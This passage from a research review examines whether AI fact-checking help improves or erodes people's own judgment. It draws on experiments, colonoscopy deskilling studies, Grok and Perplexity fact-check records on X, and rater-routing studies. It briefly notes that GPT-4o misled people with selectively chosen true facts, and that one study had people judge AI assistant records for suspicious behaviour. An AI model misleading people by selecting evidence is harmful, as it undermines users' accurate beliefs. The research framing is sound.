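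Rani and colleagues think that short-term dependence or tiredness explains at least part of the steeper drop just after using the AI. That is plausible, but the two declines differ by only 8.5 points, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that chance could produce a gap that large. Ordinary tiredness would also have lowered scores at the end of the first session, so it can explain a drop that grew over the month only if people became more tired or less engaged each time. They might have, since they received a flat fee whatever their answers.

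The study had no group without AI, which is its most serious problem and is listed in its limitations section. People who did the same task three times without a chatbot might also have declined. The statistical analysis adjusted for lasting differences between people but not for differences in difficulty between items, so a harder batch of fakes in week 4 would look like lost skill. Each person judged only four new items after using the chatbot in each session, so a fall of 15.3 points amounts to about six-tenths of one item.

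The researchers also removed six of the original 55 items because the chatbot misjudged them. This probably inflated the 21-point gain, since the chatbot would have misled some people about those six. Removing them may also have encouraged dependence by giving people no reason to doubt the chatbot. Occasional mistakes might have kept people more alert, or might have given them wrong ideas about what a fake looks like.

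People's sense of what they had learned was a poor guide to whether they had improved. Over the month, 18 of the 67 went from doubting that the AI had taught them anything to believing that it had, but the group as a whole had not improved. One participant complained in week 0 that the AI did not cite its sources, and by week 4 credited it with teaching them to cross-check stories.

### A comparison with people who had no AI

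In *Althea*, Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) included the comparison group that Rani's study lacked. They randomly assigned 640 Americans to one of three conditions. Some saw an AI's verdict on each claim with its sources. Others explored evidence with the AI's guidance and gave their own judgment as they went. The rest read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited another 321 people, who researched the claims by themselves. Ten days after the first session, everyone who returned judged five new claims without the AI:

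| | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| AI verdict with sources | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI-guided exploration | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own research | 73.2% | 77.1% |

Both kinds of AI help raised accuracy by about 25 points while people were using them, but afterwards people were neither significantly better nor worse at judging new claims. The margin of error on these later comparisons is about 8 points in each direction, so a loss as large as the 6.8 points in Rani's study could have gone unnoticed. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which proposes a standard test for such effects, separates results that show practical equivalence from those that leave the matter unresolved, and this result leaves open whether AI help causes a small loss of skill.

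People did retain some of what the AI had told them about particular claims, though this can happen without their getting better at spotting new false ones. When they saw claims from the first session again, the two AI groups judged about 58% of them correctly, compared with 49% for those who had read unrelated news. The conversations about conspiracy theories in Costello's study also had lasting effects on belief.

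The people who did their own research scored 16 points higher on new claims than those who had read unrelated news. That effect, if real, is remarkably large for one short session. But the researchers recruited this group separately, and only 46% returned for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% of the others. Churina and colleagues report that the advantage remained after a worst-case adjustment for dropout, but this cannot correct for differences between the two rounds of recruitment. The instructions also let people use any website or tool in the first session, which could include a chatbot, and some may have looked up answers again in the second. The result justifies a properly randomised trial of unaided practice, but it does not yet show that practice works this well.

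### Mathematics and reading

The strongest evidence that AI can hold back learning comes from schools. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly a thousand high school students. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, teachers first reviewed a previously taught lesson, and the researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with ChatGPT, a specially designed AI tutor or no AI. All students then took a test without AI.

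Students who used the ordinary chatbot earned grades 48% higher than students without AI during practice, but 17% lower on the test. A student who would otherwise have scored 60 on the test would score about 50. The tutor, which gave hints and drew on teachers' advice, raised practice grades by 127% and largely prevented the drop in test grades.

Students who copied answers missed practice that the comparison group got, so the 17% deficit does not necessarily mean that anyone forgot any mathematics. The test also came straight after the practice session, so reduced effort may have contributed. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, much like the participants in Rani's study.

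Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at effort. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, they randomly assigned people to solve fraction problems or answer reading questions with or without GPT-5, then took the AI away without warning and gave everyone three more questions. People could skip a question at no cost:

| | Solved, after using AI | Solved, no AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, no AI throughout |
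|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment overstated the effect. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak students with AI could stay in the study by copying answers. When the second experiment used an unaided test to decide whom to exclude, the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

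If everyone who skipped could have solved the question, the extra skipping would explain about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest might come from missed practice, or from people who answered without trying very hard. A session lasted about 15 minutes, which is probably too short for people to lose the ability to subtract fractions. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the effect could have worn off within an hour.

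Other experiments found that people lost no skill once the AI was gone, but had learned less than their assisted work suggested. *Verification Learning Theory* cites a preregistered experiment in which management consultants with GPT-4 did better on data-science tasks, but afterwards knew no more about the subject than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people scored higher while using AI than they did alone afterwards.

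These results apply only partly to judging claims. Someone who practises fractions learns a method that works on the next problem, but whether a headline is true often depends on one particular fact, and working that out may help little with the next headline. If so, people lose less when an AI replaces that practice. The results apply more closely to general habits of checking, such as looking for a second source, which people could fail to develop if an AI always did it for them. The drop in effort is probably the finding that applies best, since reading evidence is tedious and someone who has just read a summary may be less willing to start.

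### Doctors who work with and without AI

Experienced doctors, unlike students, already have a skill they could lose. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. An AI system can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined records from four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors in the study had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

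The researchers compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors carried out without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Other changes could explain the fall, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. Doctors may have been more rushed, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but not for workload. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started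 highest, as one would expect if those starting rates had been unusually high by chance.

The Polish doctors also still had the AI on other days, so the study could have picked up a habit of relying on it and not a lasting loss of skill. A Norwegian trial removed the AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

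| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This trial had no group without AI either, and its results don't rule out a fall of up to about five points among the experienced doctors. Still, it weakens the case that using AI for a few months does lasting damage to doctors' skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, concluded that doctors who trained with AI performed better later, but their study included only six doctors.

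Colonoscopy is most like checking an image for signs of manipulation. In both tasks, a person has to keep searching for something that is usually absent, and may search less carefully when a machine is searching too. Judging a written claim depends more on what people know and whether they look things up. A few months of AI help would not erase someone's knowledge of vaccines, but it might weaken their habit of checking claims.

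### AI that asks questions or gives hints

If people learn little because the AI gives them the answer, they might learn more from an AI that makes them work it out. Some evidence for this comes from Rani's conversations, which the researchers had a language model sort by style. On fake items, people whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to judge new items better just afterwards (a correlation of 0.29, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). People whose chatbot asked how confident they were tended to do worse (−0.42). Those who got the answer at the outset tended to be less accurate at the start of sessions (−0.31).

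These are only correlations, and the researchers looked at about 20 styles, so some of the weaker correlations are probably due to chance. The chatbot adapted to each person, supporting those who were right and arguing with those who were wrong. It may therefore have asked good judges more questions because they were right, without the questions teaching them anything.

In the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues, people who said they had used the AI for hints later solved 76% of problems alone, compared with 65% for those who had mostly asked for answers. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who used it for hints did no better than the group without AI, which solved 77%. The school tutor study assigned students at random and had a similar result. The tutor more than doubled practice grades and largely prevented the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, but students who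 used it do not seem to have done better afterwards than those who practised without AI.

The most direct test in fact-checking is *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind *Althea*. The researchers showed people in the United States, India and Singapore genuine photographs with false captions. Each person then got links, a written explanation, a conversation with a chatbot or no fact-check, by random assignment. The chatbot asked about the image, the source and the evidence in five steps before giving a verdict.

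The chatbot immediately made people's ratings more accurate, but by only about 0.07 points on a five-point scale. When the researchers retested 2,142 people without help a week later, they found no remaining advantage. There is only thin evidence for Jaidka and colleagues' further claim that the chatbot left people in India and Singapore worse off. Across the three countries, chatbot users' scores fell by 0.10 points more than those of the group with no fact-check, a difference that was not statistically significant. Chatbot users had started about 0.07 points ahead, so most of that fall was the loss of their early advantage, and they ended up about 0.03 points behind. In Singapore the decline appeared only on claims people had seen before, and in the United States there was no consistent effect.

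In *Althea*, people who had used guided exploration did no better on new claims than people who had simply been given a verdict. Two randomised trials have now found no lasting gains from this kind of help, but both gave people a single session, which is probably too little to build a lasting skill. Jaidka and colleagues suggest a longer course in which the chatbot demonstrates the whole procedure once, then leaves out more steps with each new claim until people do the checking themselves.

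## Records of AI fact-checking on social media

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the claims and decided who would see the AI's answer. On X, formerly Twitter, people make both choices themselves. Since March 2025, users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under a post, ask whether the post is true and get a public reply. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar bot. Researchers can read far more of these exchanges than any experiment could produce.

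### Who asks, and about what

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, identified and analysed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to the two bots between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, cite a September 2026 revision of *@Grok Is This True?* with a count of 1,555,275.

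People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In a summary on social media, Rand wrote that Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity. Both groups asked about posts by Republicans more often than posts by Democrats, and both bots rated the Republicans' posts inaccurate more often. The bots rated only posts that someone had asked about, so their ratings don't show how accurate either party's posts are in general.

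Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, randomly sampled 169,137 exchanges with Grok, in all languages, from its first three months on X. They classified 17.8% as attempts to verify something, more than twice the share that Renault and colleagues found. The two teams covered different languages and months and identified requests differently.

Few people saw Grok's answers, and the median reply got 44 views and no likes. About 77% of users in the sample asked Grok only once, and 1.5% asked five or more times. The true share of one-time users is probably lower, because someone who tagged Grok ten times could easily appear only once in a random sample of replies. The sample also leaves out anyone who checks claims privately in a chatbot app. It therefore can't show how many people check claims often enough to risk the loss of skill that researchers look for in studies of repeated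 use.

Some requests are not sincere, since users also tag the bot to mock the post's author. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026 and had a language model judge whether each was a real question. The model classified 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question.

### Many questioned posts are true

Wack and Warren found that the posts people question on X may be split about evenly between true and false, like the claims in most laboratory experiments. Grok called 40.0% of these posts true and 37.9% false, which means it rated 51.4% of the posts with a clear verdict as true. It gave a mixed answer on 20.0% of all the posts and declined to judge the rest.

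Grok could be wrong about many of these. To check, the researchers gave 600 of the queries to a Perplexity model that searches the web. When it could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. This is some evidence that Grok's verdicts are accurate, but two systems that search the same web can make the same mistakes.

If about half of the posts people question are true, a checker can help a great deal by confirming them. Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims. Wack and Warren calculated that only 8% of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". Yet in DeVerna and colleagues' headline experiment, human fact-checks helped mainly by making people believe true headlines.

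Most of Grok's answers gave users little to check. Only 30% named a source or included a link, while 60% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 10% gave a verdict with no evidence.

### Agreement with fact-checkers is not accuracy

To see how good the bots' answers were, Renault and colleagues compared them with the ratings of human fact-checkers on 100 posts:

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
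| Grok's replies on X and fact-checkers | 54.5% |
| Perplexity's replies on X and fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok 4, accessed directly, and fact-checkers | 64% |
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |

Both bots agreed with fact-checkers significantly less often than fact-checkers agreed with one another. Grok 4 did as well as a human when researchers used the version xAI offers to software developers, so the replies on X may be worse than the model can produce. The shortfall was also smaller in the revised paper. According to Wack and Warren, the revision used 188 posts and found that Grok 3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

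The 54.5% figure is Grok's rate of agreement with fact-checkers, who can be wrong themselves, so it is not the share of posts that Grok got right. Suppose two fact-checkers each judge 76% of posts correctly as true or false, and all errors are independent. They will agree on about 64% of posts, counting those they both get right and those they both get wrong (0.76² + 0.24² ≈ 0.64). A bot that never made a mistake would agree with each of them only 76% of the time. A bot that agreed with each of them 54.5% of the time would be right on about 59% of posts.

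Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both had rated and gave opposite verdicts on only 13.6%. On the remaining third, they disagreed less sharply, for instance when one called a post true and the other gave a mixed verdict. Bots and fact-checkers may often disagree in this milder way too.

Agreement with professional fact-checkers can also make a bot look better at fact-checking than it is, because a bot that finds and repeats a published fact-check will agree with the professionals even when they are wrong.

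### Bots and Community Notes

X has another correction system, Community Notes, in which users write short notes on posts they consider misleading. X displays a note once contributors who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. It never displays notes that say a post is accurate.

Wack and Warren checked Community Notes data for 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok about. Of these, 84.4% had no note of any kind and 3.3% had one on display. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. Only 55 posts already displayed a note when someone first asked Grok about them.

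The bots sometimes contradict the notes. In an early version of the paper by Renault and colleagues, cited in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), the bots rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that notes had judged misleading. Wack and Warren's figures imply a similar share for Grok, about 19% of the posts with a displayed note and a clear verdict.

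Some of these contradictions are not factual errors. About 37% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true objected to the framing, missing context, outdated information or a minor detail, and did not dispute the main claim. A reader who learns only that such a post is "true" may still be misled. GPT-4o similarly misled people largely with true facts in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues.

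#### The fall in note-writing

Users submitted substantially fewer Community Notes after Grok arrived on X in March 2025. Renault and colleagues suggest that people may be using the bots instead, but they say their data don't show that Grok caused the drop.

Indicator, a publication about digital deception, describes a working paper in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection.

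This method attributes to Grok the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. The three months before the launch included a US presidential inauguration, when political posts may have attracted unusually many notes. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were not significantly more or less likely to attract requests for notes or displayed notes. This gives no sign that Grok replaces notes on individual posts, though some contributors might have stopped writing notes altogether.

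If Grok does replace notes, readers could lose more than the people who ask Grok gain, because everyone who sees a post can see a displayed note, while the typical Grok reply gets 44 views. But AI now writes some of the notes too. Its share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator.

### Whether the answers change what people believe

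A conversation with Grok on X doesn't show what the person believed before asking. Someone who writes "is this true?" may suspect that a post is false, or may hope that Grok will confirm it in front of an opponent. Most people don't respond to Grok's answer, so researchers can't tell whether they accepted it.

The records also can't show what people would have done without the bot. A checker that is right two-thirds of the time might help a user who would otherwise have believed the post, but it might leave one who would have looked for a good news report worse off. The data from X don't measure how accurately people judge claims with or without Grok, so they can't show whether Grok improves people's judgment.

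Renault and colleagues ran a survey experiment on 1,592 people in the United States. Reading an AI fact-check shifted people's beliefs towards its verdict by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers revealed which model had written the check, responses differed by participants' party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

A chatbot's politics mattered little in the experiments by He and colleagues, but those chatbots were new to the participants. Many Americans already have an opinion of Grok and its owner, Elon Musk. If people accept or reject a verdict because of who made the AI, a more accurate model won't necessarily improve everyone's judgment.

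The survey doesn't show how using Grok on X affects people. Its participants read fact-checks that the researchers supplied, while users of X choose when to ask and which bot to trust.

### How accurate the tools are

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* is the most detailed test of AI fact-checking against professional verdicts. It gave 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say that they lacked enough information.

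The researchers scored the models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each of the six ratings equal weight. A model loses points when it misses claims that deserve a rating or gives that rating to claims that don't. Rating a "Mostly true" claim "True" counts as an error, so a low score doesn't mean that a model usually confuses truth with falsehood.

Standard models without web search scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and 46% of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Google's Gemini models rarely cited anything and did worse with search than without it.

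For each claim, the researchers then gave the models summaries of six PolitiFact articles chosen for their similarity to it. These summaries raised scores by 233% on average, and the best standard model reached 0.90. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the six included the right article for 98% of claims, so a model could score well by finding the matching summary and copying its verdict. The result shows that a good archive of fact-checks makes a chatbot much more reliable on claims in that archive, but we can infer little from it about how well a model would weigh raw evidence on a new claim.

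#### Tests of models from 2026

Newer models are better, but some still reject too many true claims. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (2026) tested seven commercial models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, with their reasoning turned off or set low. Their balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and on false ones) ranged from 62% to 79% on redacted versions of the claims.

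The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 68% to 70% of true claims as false. Their overall scores imply that they correctly identified more than 90% of false claims. GPT-3.5 had a similar bias in the headline experiment three years earlier. If half of the posts that people question are true, a model with this bias would wrongly label about a third of the posts it checked as false. The same models might do better with more reasoning and web search, as GPT-5.1 did in the experiment by He and colleagues.

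Tests that contain only false claims can't detect this bias. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is one such test, but it usefully compares chatbots with the search engines people might otherwise use. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked the six most popular chatbots in the United States 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true.

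The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left a story completely unchallenged less often than search engines did, even though NPR counted a search as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than both. NPR had a strict standard for debunking. For example, Meta AI lost credit for an answer that repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

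Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, reported that several AI models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims, both before and after it had published fact-checks of that material.

### Breaking news

Chatbots are least reliable when a story has just broken, because there is little trustworthy information for them to find. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, false footage spread on X, some AI-generated and some recycled from older conflicts. Many users asked Grok what was real. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analyzed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok's answers were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. In another case that Glauser recounts, Grok wrongly said that a transgender pilot was responsible for a helicopter crash.

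These failures continued into 2026. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) lists false statements by Grok about the attack at Bondi Beach in Australia, the killing of Alex Pretti and US strikes on Iran. Mantzarlis advises people not to rely on Grok for fast-moving news, although he thinks its verdicts may be right more often than not across large numbers of posts.

In the sample that Bobek and colleagues studied, people who wanted to verify a post asked Grok about it a median of six hours after it appeared. By then, reporters may have established the facts of a local accident, but in a war they may still be unable to reach the scene.

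## Experiments with AI rating assistants and critics

AI developers pay people to rate their systems' answers, a task much like judging whether a post on X is true. In experiments with these raters, researchers can compare the ratings with answers they trust and score the AI alone on the same material. They can therefore test whether people add anything to the AI's judgment, which they can't do with the records from X.

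### Pooled evidence on complementarity

Most combinations of people and AI have not outperformed the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments used different scales, the researchers converted each difference in performance into standard deviations.

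People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. Compared with whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse:

| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text | +0.19, not significant |

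In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule it. They point to an earlier set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI (73%) for several tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone.

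Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. The overall loss of 0.23 may be slightly too large, because the analysis always compared the human-AI pair with whichever of the two did better alone, and in a small experiment that lead is often partly luck.

The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read papers and extract the numbers. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by an average of 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves,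 so some of the extracted numbers may be wrong. The papers also measure speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, so the averages are only a rough indication of how AI affects people's ability to judge claims.

In the newer analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work. This is only a correlation, but it suggests a way to avoid the usual loss. If the AI is better overall but worse on some claims, people could judge only those and leave the rest to the AI.

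### Routing claims by confidence

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had judged each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority decided its label. The AI checker, a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The human raters were online workers with no training in fact-checking.

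The researchers used the AI's confidence to decide who should judge each sentence:

1. They ran the checker 50 times on the sentence and discarded runs with formatting errors, which left about 33 on average.
2. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became its confidence. With two possible verdicts, confidence ranged from 50% to 100%.
3. If confidence was above 62%, the AI's verdict stood.
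4. Otherwise, several people judged the sentence and their majority verdict stood. Ties counted as "inaccurate".

This sent 280 sentences to people. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. The effect on overall accuracy follows from simple arithmetic:

gain = share of claims sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

Here the gain was 280/1,918 × 10.8, or about 1.6 points, which raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was statistically significant, and the combination was more accurate than both the AI and the people, who scored 80.6% by majority vote on the full set.

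Routing worked because the AI's confidence helped predict its accuracy and because the sentences that were hard for the AI were less hard for people. The AI's accuracy was 27 points lower on the 280 sentences than on the full set, while people's accuracy was only 9 points lower.

Handing people only the sentences on which the AI is less confident cannot fix mistakes that the AI makes with high confidence. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences it kept, so even perfect human judgments on the other 280 would have brought the total to only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, which probably inflates the result a little. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the improvement did not depend on that exact choice.

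### What to show the raters

The 280 sentences are an awkward place to offer people AI help, because the AI is worse at them than the people it would be helping. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with its own group of about 70 raters, and a tenth group worked without any. The researchers built most of the nine by hiding parts of the checker's output:

- **Search results** were the AI's queries with links and snippets.
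- **Evidence** was a shorter list of quotations that the AI had selected, always shown together with the search results.
- **Reasoning** explained what the evidence implied for each claim.
- **The verdict** was the AI's answer, and some groups also saw its **confidence**.

One group saw two complete fact-checks side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not.

| What raters saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
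|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | no clear change | no clear change |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row. All figures are for individual raters, not majorities.)

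Showing raters evidence without a verdict helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did about 16 points worse than people judging the same sentences alone, which is overreliance in the strict sense. Showing the verdict and confidence score without the reasoning also caused significant overreliance.

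The opposing fact-checks caused no overreliance but didn't help either. Raters may have ignored them because they had twice as much text to read as in the next longest version. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue for both sides.

If these rates held for other sentences, raters would do better with evidence alone than with evidence, reasoning and a verdict whenever the AI was right less than about 74% of the time. Above that, they would do better with the reasoning and verdict included. But at 87.7%, the AI's accuracy on the full set, raters who saw the verdict would be right only about 81% of the time, so for this AI and these raters, using the AI's verdicts alone would be more accurate.

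Evidence alone was the only one of nine kinds of help that significantly improved overall accuracy (p = 0.023). But if none of the nine had worked, at least one result that strong would still have turned up by chance nearly one time in five, treating the tests as independent. The groups were also too small to rule out some harm from evidence when the AI was wrong. Still, Si and colleagues found much the same trade-off between passages and explanations with a different model and different claims, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

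Even accurate quotations can mislead, depending on which ones are shown. Jain's checker could show only quotations that appeared in its search results, so it could not invent a source, but it still chose which ones to show. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o misled people largely with true facts. Jain's checker was meant only to get the answer right, so the experiment did not test how raters would do with a system that picked quotations to deceive them.

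#### Paying for accuracy

Raters might rely too much on an AI because they have little reason to work hard. To test this, Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of anyone who was right at least 80% of the time. Accuracy hardly changed. Unaided raters improved from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance, although their accuracy on the sentences the AI had judged wrongly did rise, from 61.4% to 67.1%.

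Raters who saw verdicts with reasoning still followed them when the verdicts were wrong. Evidence no longer gave a significant advantage, at 72.4% compared with 68.9% for unaided raters with the same bonus. The groups with AI help did the work a week after the unaided group, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that flat fees are not the main reason people follow wrong verdicts in experiments like these.

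### Raters with practice

To get the best combined result, the researchers sent the low-confidence sentences to a new round of raters who saw the search results and evidence. Individually, these raters were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. Much of the increase came from having several people judge each sentence. With one rater per sentence, overall accuracy would be about 89.8% by the same calculation, which is still better than the AI alone.

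The researchers had opened this round to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the raters had practice, and no unaided group worked at the same time. In a later wave, with raters from the same pool, they did run the groups side by side:

| Who judged the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| First wave, no help | 89.3% |
| Middle round, with evidence | 91.3% |
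| Later wave, no help | 90.3% |
| Later wave, with evidence | 90.5% |
| Later wave, with evidence, reasoning and verdict | 89.3% |
| Later wave, with all of these and confidence | 88.9% |

By then, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 hard ones, they scored 74.1%. Seeing evidence no longer helped raters on these, and those who saw everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, scored 70.0%, a statistically significant loss.

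The side-by-side comparison is the fairer test of whether evidence helps, and there the benefit for practised raters was 0.2 points. Practice probably accounts for a good part of the two-point difference between 89.3% and 91.3%. The waves also differed in how many people judged each sentence, which affects majority verdicts, so comparisons between waves are only approximate.

Jain and colleagues conclude that complementarity changes over time, and that helpers must change as raters improve. That seems right, though the experiment does not establish why the raters got better. They may have learned from practice on this task or on similar tasks for other teams, or the weaker raters may have left the pool. The improvement is also not evidence that the AI taught them to check facts, because the researchers did not compare how accurate people who had used the AI and people who had not were when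 they later worked without it.

### A broader test with almost no gain

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether routing works beyond fact-checking. Rishub Jain, a lead author of the DeepMind study, directed the project. The team collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, including science exams, logic puzzles, long stories and factual questions that need a web search. Three of the sources contained records of AI assistants at work, and the task was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, and 420 online workers provided the unaided human answers.

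The researchers left one source out of the routing test because the AI was already right on 98% of its questions. They set the routing thresholds using 40% of the remaining questions and measured accuracy on the other 952, so fitting the thresholds to the test questions could not inflate the results, as it might have in Jain's study. The best routing method was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone and 49.9% for the human majority.

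That gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions out of 952. Three were factual search questions, which are the most like Jain's task, and one was a science question. The experiment had almost no chance of distinguishing a gain this small from no gain.

#### Why routing failed

Most of the questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong were too hard for the raters as well. The human majority was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so sending each question to whichever would answer it correctly would have raised accuracy to about 78%.

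The AI's confidence also did little to identify the questions where people could help. In both studies, low confidence picked out questions that the AI found hard, but only in Jain's did people do better than the AI on them:

| | All, Jain | Least confident, Jain | All, Xu | Least confident, Xu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 49.9% | 35.2% |

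By the formula above, giving people all 122 questions the AI was least confident about in Xu's test would have lowered overall accuracy by about 0.3 points. With the fitted thresholds, the AI answered between 93% and 99% of the questions, which avoided this loss.

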